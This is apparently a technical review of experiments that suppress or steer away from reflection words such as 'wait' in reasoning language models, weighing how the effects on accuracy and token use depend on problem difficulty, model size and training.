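The evidence comes from a few continuations out of about 1,000, all for one easy problem, and some of the printed text is close to gibberish. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector is also one and a half times as long as the model's own activation vector. Adding almost any vector that long might disturb the text, so the results need to be compared with the effect of adding an equally long vector in a random direction.

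Researchers tested 100 MATH-500 problems on which the model had written "wait", 81 of which it had answered correctly. They strengthened one feature at a time during the first 100 tokens. Three features that lower the probability of "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%, but they made the median response 21% to 39% longer. One feature that raises the probability cut accuracy to 61% and made the median response 45% longer. So making "wait" less likely by strengthening internal features doesn't necessarily save tokens. These features also produce behaviours such as restarting, which takes more tokens whether or not the restart begins with "wait".

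### Information peaks at "so", "let" and "wait"

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of these words in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They use a measure of statistical dependence to estimate the mutual information between the model's internal state at each token and its state when it reads the correct answer, which is how much one state reveals about the other. The value is low for most tokens but peaks suddenly at a few, between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens across six reasoning models.

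The researchers identified the model's most likely word at each peak. These words, which they call thinking tokens, include "so", "let", "hmm", "okay", "wait" and "therefore". They conclude that the words are crucial to reasoning.

However, the list also includes many words that don't signal reflection. The most frequent peak words include "So", "Let" and "The" in the distilled models, and "To", "the" and "we" in QwQ-32B. The responses in this analysis average only about 500 tokens, so they seem to cover just the opening of the reasoning, where words like "okay" and "let" are common and most corrections haven't happened yet.

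The measured state also comes from the step that produces the word, so the model calculates it using only the text before that word. A peak at "wait" could therefore mean that the model already had useful information before writing the word. That fits the label explanation at least as well as the idea that writing the word creates the information.

Qian and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Let $H$ be the initial uncertainty about the right answer, and let $g_t$ be what the model's state at token $t$ reveals about that answer beyond what the earlier states already revealed. For a response of $T$ tokens, they show that the probability of error is at most

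$$\frac{H - (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)}{2}$$

More information in the states therefore allows a lower error rate, provided the model uses it as well as possible. But each $g_t$ counts only new information, while the peaks measure the total dependence between one state and the answer. A recall "wait" could have a high peak because the model has already solved the problem, and still add nothing to the sum. The bound applies to any sequence of states and doesn't treat peaks or particular words differently.

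### Banning the words as a test

Mutual information can't show what the words do, but Qian and colleagues also set the probability of some of the thinking tokens to zero and measured accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. As a control, they banned the same number of other tokens, chosen at random. Banning thinking tokens lowered accuracy substantially, while banning the random tokens had little effect.

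The result is less decisive than it sounds. If the control tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary, most would be words that a model almost never writes when solving mathematics problems, so banning them would change nothing. A fair control would ban words as common as the thinking tokens. Those tokens include "so", "therefore", "if" and "to", and the loss could come from blocking the words the model ordinarily uses to state a step. CALM's word tests give some reason to suspect this, since accuracy fell when the late ban also covered "so", "therefore" and three other connectives.

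Accuracy didn't fall steadily as Qian and colleagues banned more words, and at some points it rose. They found that a model unable to write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, which they think explains some of the improvement. They take the fluctuations as further support for the importance of the words. One could equally conclude that the exact word matters little when a near-synonym will do. (It also shows that the ban covered only some spellings of "wait".)

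In one experiment, they didn't restrict which words the model could write. Instead, whenever it wrote a thinking token, they ran its internal state through one of the layers a second time. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 20% of its original score. With 30 problems and a temperature of 0, that is likely only two or three more right answers. If the gain is real, extra computation at these points is useful, but the word itself may or may not be.

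Hwang and colleagues also ran a suppression test, with three runs on each of three benchmarks. They divided words into those more common in correct responses, such as "therefore" and "first", and those more common in incorrect ones, such as "alternatively" and "if". They banned each group separately and then both together.

| Model | No ban | Ban on words from right responses | Ban on words from wrong responses | Both banned |
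| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

For the first two models, banning words associated with wrong answers did more harm than banning words associated with right ones. We would expect this if the models use "wait" and "alternatively" to recover from mistakes. It also suggests that a word shouldn't be banned simply because it is common in failures.

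But the word lists make the loss hard to interpret. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the group of words taken from wrong responses is "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". For QwQ-32B, it is "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", without "wait". QwQ-32B still lost 4.6 points, more than the R1 model's 3.7, so a loss doesn't require banning "wait". Having to write mathematics without "the" and "if" could plausibly cause the loss by itself.

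The differences are also close in size to the noise. AIME contributes only 90 answers over three runs, and if the benchmarks count equally, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The same caution applies to s1.1's gain of 4.7 points, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to superficial habits learned from a small training set. They did not ban rethinks and recalls separately, and they acknowledge that finding out what each use of "wait" does would require intervening on them one at a time.

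Liu and colleagues side with researchers who think the words contribute little. They cite Yu and colleagues (2026), who call such words anthropomorphic reflection markers and, in Liu and colleagues' summary, find that they mainly affect how reasoning looks and which reasoning gets sampled. The effect on sampling may still matter. If writing "wait" makes the model more likely to sample a line of reasoning in which it finds its mistake, the word is useful even though the model learned nothing new from it.

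Liu and colleagues also cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which found similar self-reflection in base models before any reasoning training and concluded that it doesn't indicate reasoning ability. This weakens the case that "wait" signals a newly learned skill. But it doesn't show that a trained model can do without the word, because training may have made that self-reflection useful.

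### Separating the two explanations

The two explanations make different predictions, and the existing experiments test some of them.

| Test | If the word does the work | If the word only labels it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the word and look for checks | Checks disappear | Checks continue in other words | They continued in the Qwen3-32B example, but the deliberation mostly disappeared in the QvQ example |
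| Ban the word and measure length | Whole passages disappear | Little changes | NoWait and CALM both removed far more text than the words themselves |
| Examine the model just before the word | No particular sign of a check is needed | The coming check is already detectable | Troitskii and colleagues found features that affect both "wait" and restarts |
| Insert the word | More checks and corrections follow | Little changes | Adding "Wait" raised accuracy in some of the s1 and AlphaOne tests and lowered it in others |
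| Plant a mistake and ban the word | The model recovers less often | The model recovers as often | TIP recovered less often than CyclicReflex, which encourages reflection first |

In the first two rows, some checks survive without the words, but a lot of text disappears with them, so neither extreme fits. The most plausible explanation is that the model is often already inclined to check, and writing "wait" makes it much more likely to do so. Under the ban, the model uses another phrase, such as "Hold on", if the inclination is strong, and otherwise continues on its current path. The ban would tend to remove the less useful checks if the model were always more inclined to check after making a mistake. Kou and colleagues' tests with planted errors suggest that it often is, but their model didn't immediately write "wait" after about a quarter of those errors.

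The last row of the table is the weakest, because it compares two interventions that also differ in timing. A cleaner experiment would change one word and nothing else. The researcher would take a response up to the point where the model wrote "Wait", which gives a fixed text $x$, and sample many continuations in two ways. One set would keep "Wait", and the other would draw a different next word, as a ban does. The effect of the word on checking is then

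$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{check} \mid x, \text{"Wait"}) - P(\text{check} \mid x, \text{another word})$$

$\Delta$ should be close to zero if the word only labels a check the model would make anyway, and close to the full rate of checking after "Wait" if the word alone causes the check. Comparing the final answers in the two sets would show whether the lost checks mattered, and doing this separately for rethinks and recalls would test whether recalls can be removed with little effect on the answers. The second set would have to keep the ban in place for a while, or the model could write "wait" one word later. Troitskii and colleagues have prepared 350 pieces of reasoning that end just before a "wait", which could serve as the starting texts.

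## How the effect depends on problem difficulty

On harder problems, a model has more chances to drop a good approach too early, which a penalty on switching words could prevent. It also has more chances to make a mistake, which a penalty on "wait" could stop it from finding. Suppression could therefore help most or do the most harm on the hardest problems.

### Harder problems bring more switching

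People graded the problems in MATH-500 from level 1 to level 5, so the levels don't depend on how any model performs. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested went through more thoughts at higher levels, and concluded that models switch thoughts more often on harder problems. But the responses also got longer, so the extra thoughts may only reflect the extra length.

In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure premature switching directly by counting the thoughts in each response that are shorter than 100 tokens, which they treat as underthinking. The count rises steadily with the MATH-500 level and is higher in wrong responses than in right ones. This is a raw count too, so a response twice as long with the same mix of thoughts scores twice as high. A short thought may also be a bad idea that the model was right to drop. The threshold doesn't fit their own illustration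 of underthinking, an R1 response with 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each.

When R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Yan and colleagues found that 25.8% of its reasoning steps were reflective on easy problems and 37.5% on hard ones. These figures are shares rather than counts, so they adjust for the length of the reasoning. The model was also less certain of its words just before a reflective step, with a mean entropy of 0.73 nats compared with 0.60 before other steps. Some of the extra reflection on hard problems therefore seems to come from real uncertainty.

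The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek's distilled models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the number of reflection words also rises with problem complexity in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and in Qwen3-Thinking. There is good evidence that models reflect and switch more on harder problems, but much weaker evidence that the extra switches are premature.

### TIP on three benchmarks

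Wang and colleagues tested TIP, their temporary penalty on switching words, on QwQ-32B-Preview. They used three benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem, and included only the 134 level 5 problems from MATH-500.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain, at most | Share of wrong answers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.6% |
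| GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 9.4% |

The gain is larger where the model was less accurate, as the underthinking explanation predicts. But a less accurate model also has more room to improve, up to 61.7 points from 38.3% compared with 16.9 points from 83.1%. The last column allows for this by giving the share of wrong answers that TIP removed, which was about the same on MATH-500 and GPQA and larger on AIME. The difference between GPQA and AIME is 5.9 points with a standard error of up to about 4, so even that could be chance.

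AIME also had an advantage unrelated to difficulty, because Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty on earlier AIME exams. Those settings may suit multiple-choice science questions less well.

The underthinking score also doesn't explain why AIME gained the most. Without TIP, QwQ-32B-Preview's score, averaged over wrong responses only, was about 69% on level 5 of MATH-500, 66% on AIME and 59% on GPQA. By this measure, its wrong responses on AIME were no more wasteful than those on level 5, where TIP hardly helped.

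Fan and colleagues also ran TIP on benchmarks of different difficulty, using three distilled models and three Qwen3 models. TIP raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point on MATH-500 and 1.1 points on AIME 2024 and 2025, so it shows no sign of helping more on the harder tests. But the AIME average has a standard error of up to 4 points, so these results don't rule out a gain as large as QwQ-32B-Preview's.

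### Groups made from the model's own answers

The most direct claim about difficulty comes from another experiment by Fan and colleagues. They sorted R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to MATH-500 into three groups with K-means, a method that groups similar data points, using only the length of each answer and the number of reflection words in it. The model's accuracy was 92% in the group they called easy, 71% in medium and 21% in hard. TIP raised accuracy in the hard group and lowered it in the other two.

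The circular seating problem, which the model got right without TIP and wrong with it, is in the medium group. The model got 29% of the answers in that group wrong even without TIP, so it could also have gotten this problem wrong in a second run without TIP.

The same objection applies to the whole comparison, since an answer may be long because the problem is hard or because the model happened to go astray on that attempt. If the answers used to form the groups also supply the baseline accuracy, running the model again without suppressing any words would tend to raise accuracy in the hard group and lower it in the easy one.

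Suppose a model attempts 100 equally difficult problems. On each, it has an 80% chance of solving the problem in a short response and a 20% chance of writing a long response and failing. After one run, 80 problems look easy and have an accuracy of 100%, while 20 look hard and have an accuracy of 0%. In a second run with the same settings, both groups should score about 80%, so the hard group gains about 80 points and the easy group loses about 20 without any change to the model or the problems.

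Real problems do differ in difficulty, so the effect in MATH-500 must be much smaller, but it would go in the same direction. Suppose $A_1$ is a group's accuracy in the run that formed the groups, $A_2$ its accuracy in a second unmodified run, and $A_{\text{TIP}}$ its accuracy with the penalty. Then

$$A_{\text{TIP}} - A_1 = (A_{\text{TIP}} - A_2) + (A_2 - A_1)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of TIP, and the second is the effect of running the model again. Fan and colleagues report accuracies of 92%, 71% and 21% for the groups they formed, but they don't appear to have run the unmodified model a second time, which would be needed to separate the two terms.

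The overall results fit the objection. TIP raised the model's MATH-500 score only from 86% to 87%, and rerunning the model would also produce gains and losses that nearly cancel. The hard group must also be small. If the groups come from a run that scored 86%, the hard group has fewer than 50 of the 500 problems, because a larger group at 21% would pull the overall score below 86%. The model would have solved only about ten of them, so a few lucky answers could produce a visible gain.

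Another of their results suggests that the resampling effect wasn't large. CyclicReflex, their method of alternating a penalty and a boost, raised accuracy in all three groups, including the easy group, where generating new answers should have lowered the score. Comparing CyclicReflex with TIP avoids the resampling problem, because neither method's answers were used to form the groups. CyclicReflex did better than TIP on easy and medium problems, although it may have benefited from more tuning.

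The 8,192-token limit is another complication. Responses that reached it were long and usually wrong, which would put them in the hard group. TIP could therefore raise that group's accuracy just by helping a few of them finish.

A second unmodified run, with the groups kept as they are, would settle the resampling question and need only 500 more responses. Grouping the existing results by MATH-500's own difficulty levels would need no new responses, but a level 5 problem isn't necessarily hard for a given model. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 83.1% of level 5 problems, while accuracy in Fan and colleagues' hard group was only 21%.

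### Groups made from repeated answers

Yan and colleagues grouped MATH-500 problems by how often R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved them in ten unmodified attempts. They then steered the model away from reflection.

| Success rate without steering | Problems | Accuracy | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80% | 399 | 98.0% → 94.8% | −33.2% |
| 50% to 80% | 41 | 60.0% → 53.2% | −26.3% |
| Under 50% | 60 | 12.5% → 12.3% | −20.0% |

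The model lost the most accuracy on problems it solved only some of the time, which makes sense if checking the work can decide the result on those problems. But there were so many easy problems that they accounted for about 13 of the 16 right answers lost per run. Losses on easy problems can therefore cause most of the drop in a benchmark's average score.

Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest problems. Yan and colleagues suggest that reflection doesn't help much on these problems. Accuracy on them also started at only 12.5%, so it had little room to fall.

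Ten attempts measure difficulty much better than one, but resampling could still matter if the same ten attempts were also used as the baseline. Suppose resampling caused one point of the easiest group's loss. That is four right answers per run, and resampling should add about four among the other 101 problems, which would hide a loss of about four points there. The average loss from suppression would then be about 2 points on the easiest problems and nearly 7 on the rest, instead of about 3 on both.

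### Permanent bans on easy and hard tests

Banning the words for the whole response sometimes produces the opposite pattern to TIP. When Song and colleagues reran NoWait, accuracy fell far more on AIME than on GSM8K or MATH-500. In NoWait's original tests, distilled models also lost more accuracy on harder benchmarks, though their training may matter as much as the difficulty.

This can be consistent with TIP's gains, because a model under TIP can still write "wait" when it finds a mistake. A model seldom needs to correct itself on a school problem, so suppression may do little harm there, while a long AIME solution has many more places to go wrong. The experiments also use different models and settings, so the type of suppression is only one possible reason for the different results.

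Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found a different pattern. They banned about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "I", "we" and "let". With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K and rose from 21.6% to 23.4% on AIME 2024. They averaged five runs, so the GSM8K loss is more than three standard errors, while the AIME gain is about three answers out of 150.

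The loss on GSM8K may have little to do with checking. When Yu and colleagues instead banned ordinary words that the model used about as often, accuracy fell further, to 88.4%. Losing common vocabulary seems to be enough to cause errors on easy problems. They also used another language model to look for reflection in the responses, and found that banning "wait" and "alternatively" removed it from almost none of the GSM8K responses. In one response under that ban, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

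The AIME result is weak evidence about hard problems because responses were limited to 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the same model, unmodified and with a limit of 32,768, scored 55.5% and averaged 14,663 tokens per response. The 4,096-token limit therefore probably cut off most responses before the model could finish, let alone correct a late mistake. A limit this tight also tends to favour a ban, because shorter responses are more likely to fit within it.

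### Code, general knowledge and tools

Results outside mathematics are harder to interpret because subject and format change along with difficulty. Yu and colleagues' ban raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, and from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Each test has thousands of questions, so sampling noise can't explain these gains. The gains suggest that reasoning outside mathematics depends less on exact intermediate calculations and backtracking, so a ban interferes less.

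The token limit could also explain the gains. Without the ban, the 1.5B version of the model scored only 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among up to ten options, so many of its responses must have lacked a usable answer. If some of the 7B model's responses also lacked one, the ban could have raised accuracy by letting more of them finish within the limit.

Yan and colleagues tested their steering method on three subjects from the original MMLU, averaging ten runs. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 79.6% in high-school computer science, from 56.5% to 50.1% in professional accounting and from 62.1% to 60.5% in formal logic. Its accuracy fell most in the subject where it had been highest, so suppression may not be safe just because a test is easy. The accuracy of the two larger models they tested changed by less than a percentage point in every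 subject.

Reducing reflection did not lower accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The same steering cut reasoning by 20% to 24% across the three models, while accuracy rose by 1.4 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.8 points for QwQ-32B, and stayed at 95.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. All three models already solved at least 84% of the problems, so these results are weak evidence about difficult programming.

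LiveCodeBench is harder, and TIP's results there are mixed. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, TIP lowered the accuracy of two distilled models, but two of the three Qwen3 models gained 1 point and the third did not change. In Song and colleagues' rerun of NoWait, the ban made little difference to most models when they had to call software tools.

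## How the effect depends on model size and training

Banning words such as "wait" with NoWait hardly changed the average mathematics scores of three RL-trained models. Distilled models lost more accuracy, and Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that these models can't reason properly without "wait".

### NoWait across the Qwen3 family

Their main evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They class Qwen3-32B as RL-trained and the 4B, 8B and 14B versions as distilled. Each table cell gives accuracy without the ban, then with it.

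| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 69.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | 59.6% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | 53.5% → 76.3% (probably an error) |

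The distilled models lost 4.7 to 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 13.3 to 16.7 on AIME 2025. The paper reports drops of over 5 and over 12 points, but only the 14B model lost more than 5 on AIME 2024. Averaged over both exams, the distilled models lost about 10 points more than the 32B model, a difference of roughly twice its standard error.

Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned. A distilled model learns to copy whole chains of thought, including the words that connect the steps. On this account, banning those words breaks up the structure of the reasoning, and the model then fails to check its work on hard problems. An RL-trained model developed its reasoning through its own attempts, so it presumably depends less on particular words.

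If so, distilled models should keep fewer of their checks under the ban. The paper doesn't count checks in either kind of model. Its example of a model that kept checking under the ban is Qwen3-32B.

Most of the contrast comes from AIME 2025, where the scores without the ban look odd because all three distilled models, even the 4B one, beat the 32B model. With the ban, the four models rank by size, as expected. In *ThinkBrake*, Song and colleagues tested three of the same models without a ban and got 59.6% for the 4B model, 69.2% for the 14B and 68.3% for the 32B. The first two scores are 9 to 10 points below NoWait's baselines, while the third is close to its baseline.

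If NoWait's scores with the ban were compared with Song and colleagues' baselines, the 4B model would lose 2.9 points, the 14B 7.9 and the 32B 3.9, and most of the contrast between them would disappear. Song and colleagues gave most models a tighter token limit, which may have made their baselines somewhat low, so the true losses could lie between these figures and the ones measured against NoWait's own baselines.

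The claim that distilled models lose more as problems get harder has a similar weakness. Their losses were about three times as large on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, but the two tests were about equally hard for them. Without the ban, the 4B model scored 70.0% on both, and the other two scored within 3 points of their 2024 results on AIME 2025.

The RL-trained model, Qwen3-32B, had no advantage on GPQA Diamond, where it lost 6.1 points, compared with 4.8 for the 14B model and 5.4 for the 8B. It also had no clear advantage when Song and colleagues reran NoWait with a shorter word list. Averaged over the two AIME exams, Qwen3-32B lost about 10 points, Qwen3-14B about 7 and Qwen3-4B about 11. Those scores look like single runs, so the ranking of the models means little, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy did fall.

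### Separating size from training

Even if the contrast is real, training may not be the cause, because the distilled Qwen3 models are also the smaller ones. A smaller model probably makes more mistakes, so it may need "wait" more often to catch them, regardless of how it was trained.

Let $L$ be the accuracy a model loses under the ban. The comparison within Qwen3 combines two effects:

$$L_{\text{small, distilled}} - L_{\text{large, RL}} = (L_{\text{small, distilled}} - L_{\text{large, distilled}}) + (L_{\text{large, distilled}} - L_{\text{large, RL}})$$

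The effect of size is the difference in results between a small and a large distilled model, and the effect of training is the difference between that large distilled model and a large model trained another way. The NoWait experiments didn't include a large distilled model, so neither effect can be calculated from them.

Comparing NoWait's effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the RL-trained QwQ-32B would come close to isolating the effect of training, because the two models have about the same number of parameters and started from the same base model. Running NoWait on R1's distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters would come close to isolating the effect of size. Anyone can download these models, so neither experiment would require training a new one.

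Existing results are only weak evidence of how model size changes the effect. On AIME 2025, the losses from suppression grew with model size, from 13.3 points for the 4B model to 14.6 and then 16.7 for the 14B. These differences are within the noise, but they don't support the idea that the losses occur because the models are small, since larger models should then lose less.

Results for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus also suggest that training matters. It has 14 billion parameters, about as many as Qwen3-14B, but its training included reinforcement learning. With NoWait, it gained an average of 1.3 points over the two AIME exams. Song and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning, the same model without the reinforcement learning, and it lost an average of 7.3 points. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but the two teams used different word lists and settings,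 and the gap of 8.6 points is hardly more than its standard error of up to about 8.

Other results count against training as the explanation. When Hwang and colleagues banned words common in wrong responses, the RL-trained QwQ-32B lost slightly more accuracy than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of about the same size, although the banned words differed.

Yan and colleagues' steering experiment fits the size explanation better. On academic subjects, steering away from reflection lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy but hardly affected R1-Distill-Qwen-14B or QwQ-32B. The 14B model learned by imitation, like the 8B model, but its accuracy was as stable as that of QwQ-32B, which was trained with RL. The 8B model also comes from a different family, Llama, so size isn't the only difference here either.

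### The same distilled models under other methods

Methods that suppressed fewer words or started later did much less harm to distilled models. Huang and colleagues ran CGRS, their certainty-based ban on four words, on the same three Qwen3 models and averaged the results over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average token saving | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
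| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% → 72.5% | 38.1% | 60.0% → 56.7% | 53.5% → 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% → 75.9% | 29.3% | 61.1% → 61.1% | 57.7% → 59.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% → 80.8% | 25.4% | 68.9% → 70.0% | 64.0% → 65.2% |

The comparison is clearest on GPQA Diamond, where CGRS raised the scores of the 8B and 14B models by 2.1 and 1.2 points, while NoWait lowered them by 5.4 and 4.8. The average changes differ by more than two and a half standard errors. CGRS also removed a larger share of both models' tokens.

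On AIME 2024, CGRS cut the three models' token use by 24% to 31%, and NoWait cut it by about 23%. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points with CGRS and 4.9 with NoWait, a difference that could be chance. The unmodified models scored 10 to 16 points lower in the CGRS experiments than in the NoWait experiments. A tighter token limit could explain this, and it would make any method that shortens responses look better.

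Liu and colleagues tested CALM on two other distilled models that lost accuracy with NoWait, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. CALM starts later than NoWait and suppresses only three words. The table gives the change in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark | NoWait | CALM with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 31.3% (−40%) | 36.7% → 42.2% (−22%) |
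| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA Diamond | 49.1% → 40.9% (−4%) | 47.1% → 48.5% (−31%) |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | AIME 2025 | 44.7% → 33.3% (−38%) | 51.1% → 51.1% (−15%) |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | GPQA Diamond | 54.1% → 42.8% (−26%) | 48.0% → 47.0% (−17%) |

With NoWait, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 8.2 points on GPQA Diamond although its responses became only 4% shorter, so a lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain the loss. The ban may have disrupted ordinary sentences or sent a few responses into loops that ran to the token limit, which would lower accuracy and keep the average length high. CALM shortened the same model's answers far more, and the score rose slightly.

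The mathematics comparison is less fair to NoWait because Wang, Feng and colleagues ran these two models without their chat templates on mathematics problems, which may have weakened the models even before any words were suppressed. Unmodified R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 73.0% on AMC 2023 in their experiments, compared with 87.5% in the CGRS experiments and 89.2% in the CALM experiments.

TIP applies its penalty early in each thought. On AIME 2024, it raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 2.7 points and that of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, by 1.0 point. Both gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the student depended more on the penalised words than the teacher did.

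Distilled models can do without some reflection words for part of their reasoning, although banning many of them from the first token harms the models. Comparing the studies can't show which difference matters most, because their word lists, timing and test settings all differ. Huang and colleagues varied only the suppression rule when they compared CGRS with constant suppression, but they tested just one distilled model. Repeating that test on QwQ-32B would show whether an RL-trained model tolerates constant suppression better than the distilled one.

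### Size among models with similar training

The three Qwen3 models in the CGRS experiments are all distilled, so comparing them comes closer to testing size alone. The smallest, the 4B model, had the largest reduction in tokens and was the only one whose average accuracy fell. But each average accuracy change has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between −2.0 for the 4B model and +0.7 for the 14B could easily be noise. QwQ-32B, which is larger and RL-trained, had results much like those of the 8B model.

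CALM's results cover a wider range of model sizes, and all the models were trained on R1's reasoning. The last column excludes GPQA and weights every mathematics problem equally.

| Model | Token saving | Change in average accuracy | Change in mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.0% | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.6% | +0.1 | −0.3 |

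None of the columns changes steadily with model size. The mathematics changes have standard errors of about a point, so a large effect of size would probably be visible, but a small one wouldn't. Any effect of size might also be larger with a harsher intervention, since CALM doesn't change the early reasoning. Liu and colleagues report similar savings, 14% to 18.9%, for six more models with up to 32 billion parameters.

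Fan and colleagues tested CyclicReflex and TIP on distilled Qwen3 models with five benchmarks. TIP raised average accuracy by 2.8 points for the 4B model, 0.4 for the 8B and 0.6 for the 14B. The smallest model gained the most from TIP's penalty, but it was the only one to lose accuracy with CGRS.

Fan and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens probably explains this better than model size does. The limit must have left many of Qwen3-4B's responses unfinished, so a method could raise the model's score just by helping a few of them finish.

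The gain from CyclicReflex does not consistently rise or fall with model size. It raised the average by 6.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.8 for the 8B model and 5.0 for the 14B. Among R1's distilled models, however, the 1.5B model gained an average of 4.0 points over four mathematics benchmarks, less than the 7B model's 6.3.

### Which models researchers have tested

The table lists the models in each method's original study, grouped by their main form of training.

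| Method | When it suppresses words | Trained mainly by imitation | RL-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIP | First 600 tokens of each thought | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| NoWait | Throughout | Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B; R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Nemotron-Nano-8B | QwQ-32B; Qwen3-32B; Phi-4-reasoning-plus; Kimi-VL-A3B; QvQ-72B-Preview |
| CyclicReflex | Half of each cycle | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B; R1-Distill-Llama-8B; Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | None |
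| CGRS | When trial answers look certain | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; R1-Distill-Llama-8B; Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | QwQ-32B; Qwen3-32B |
| CALM | After ten steps and four matching trial answers | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 14B and 32B; R1-Distill-Llama-8B; Nemotron-Nano-8B; Qwen3-4B, 8B and 30B-A3B | QwQ-32B; Qwen3-32B |

(The TIP and NoWait studies also used QwQ-32B-Preview, whose developers didn't disclose its training.)

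These models all date from 2024 or 2025, even those in the CALM paper, which came out in October 2026. Only two are much larger than 32 billion parameters. QvQ-72B-Preview was used only in NoWait's image and video tests, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, only in the TIP experiments. None of these five studies completely banned the words in a text-only model larger than about 32 billion parameters.

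The same savings may not apply to models released in 2026. If a newer model already reasons more briefly, a ban has less to remove, and the checks the model still makes may be the useful ones. A much stronger model might also make fewer mistakes on AIME, so it could lose little accuracy there but still need its checks on harder problems.
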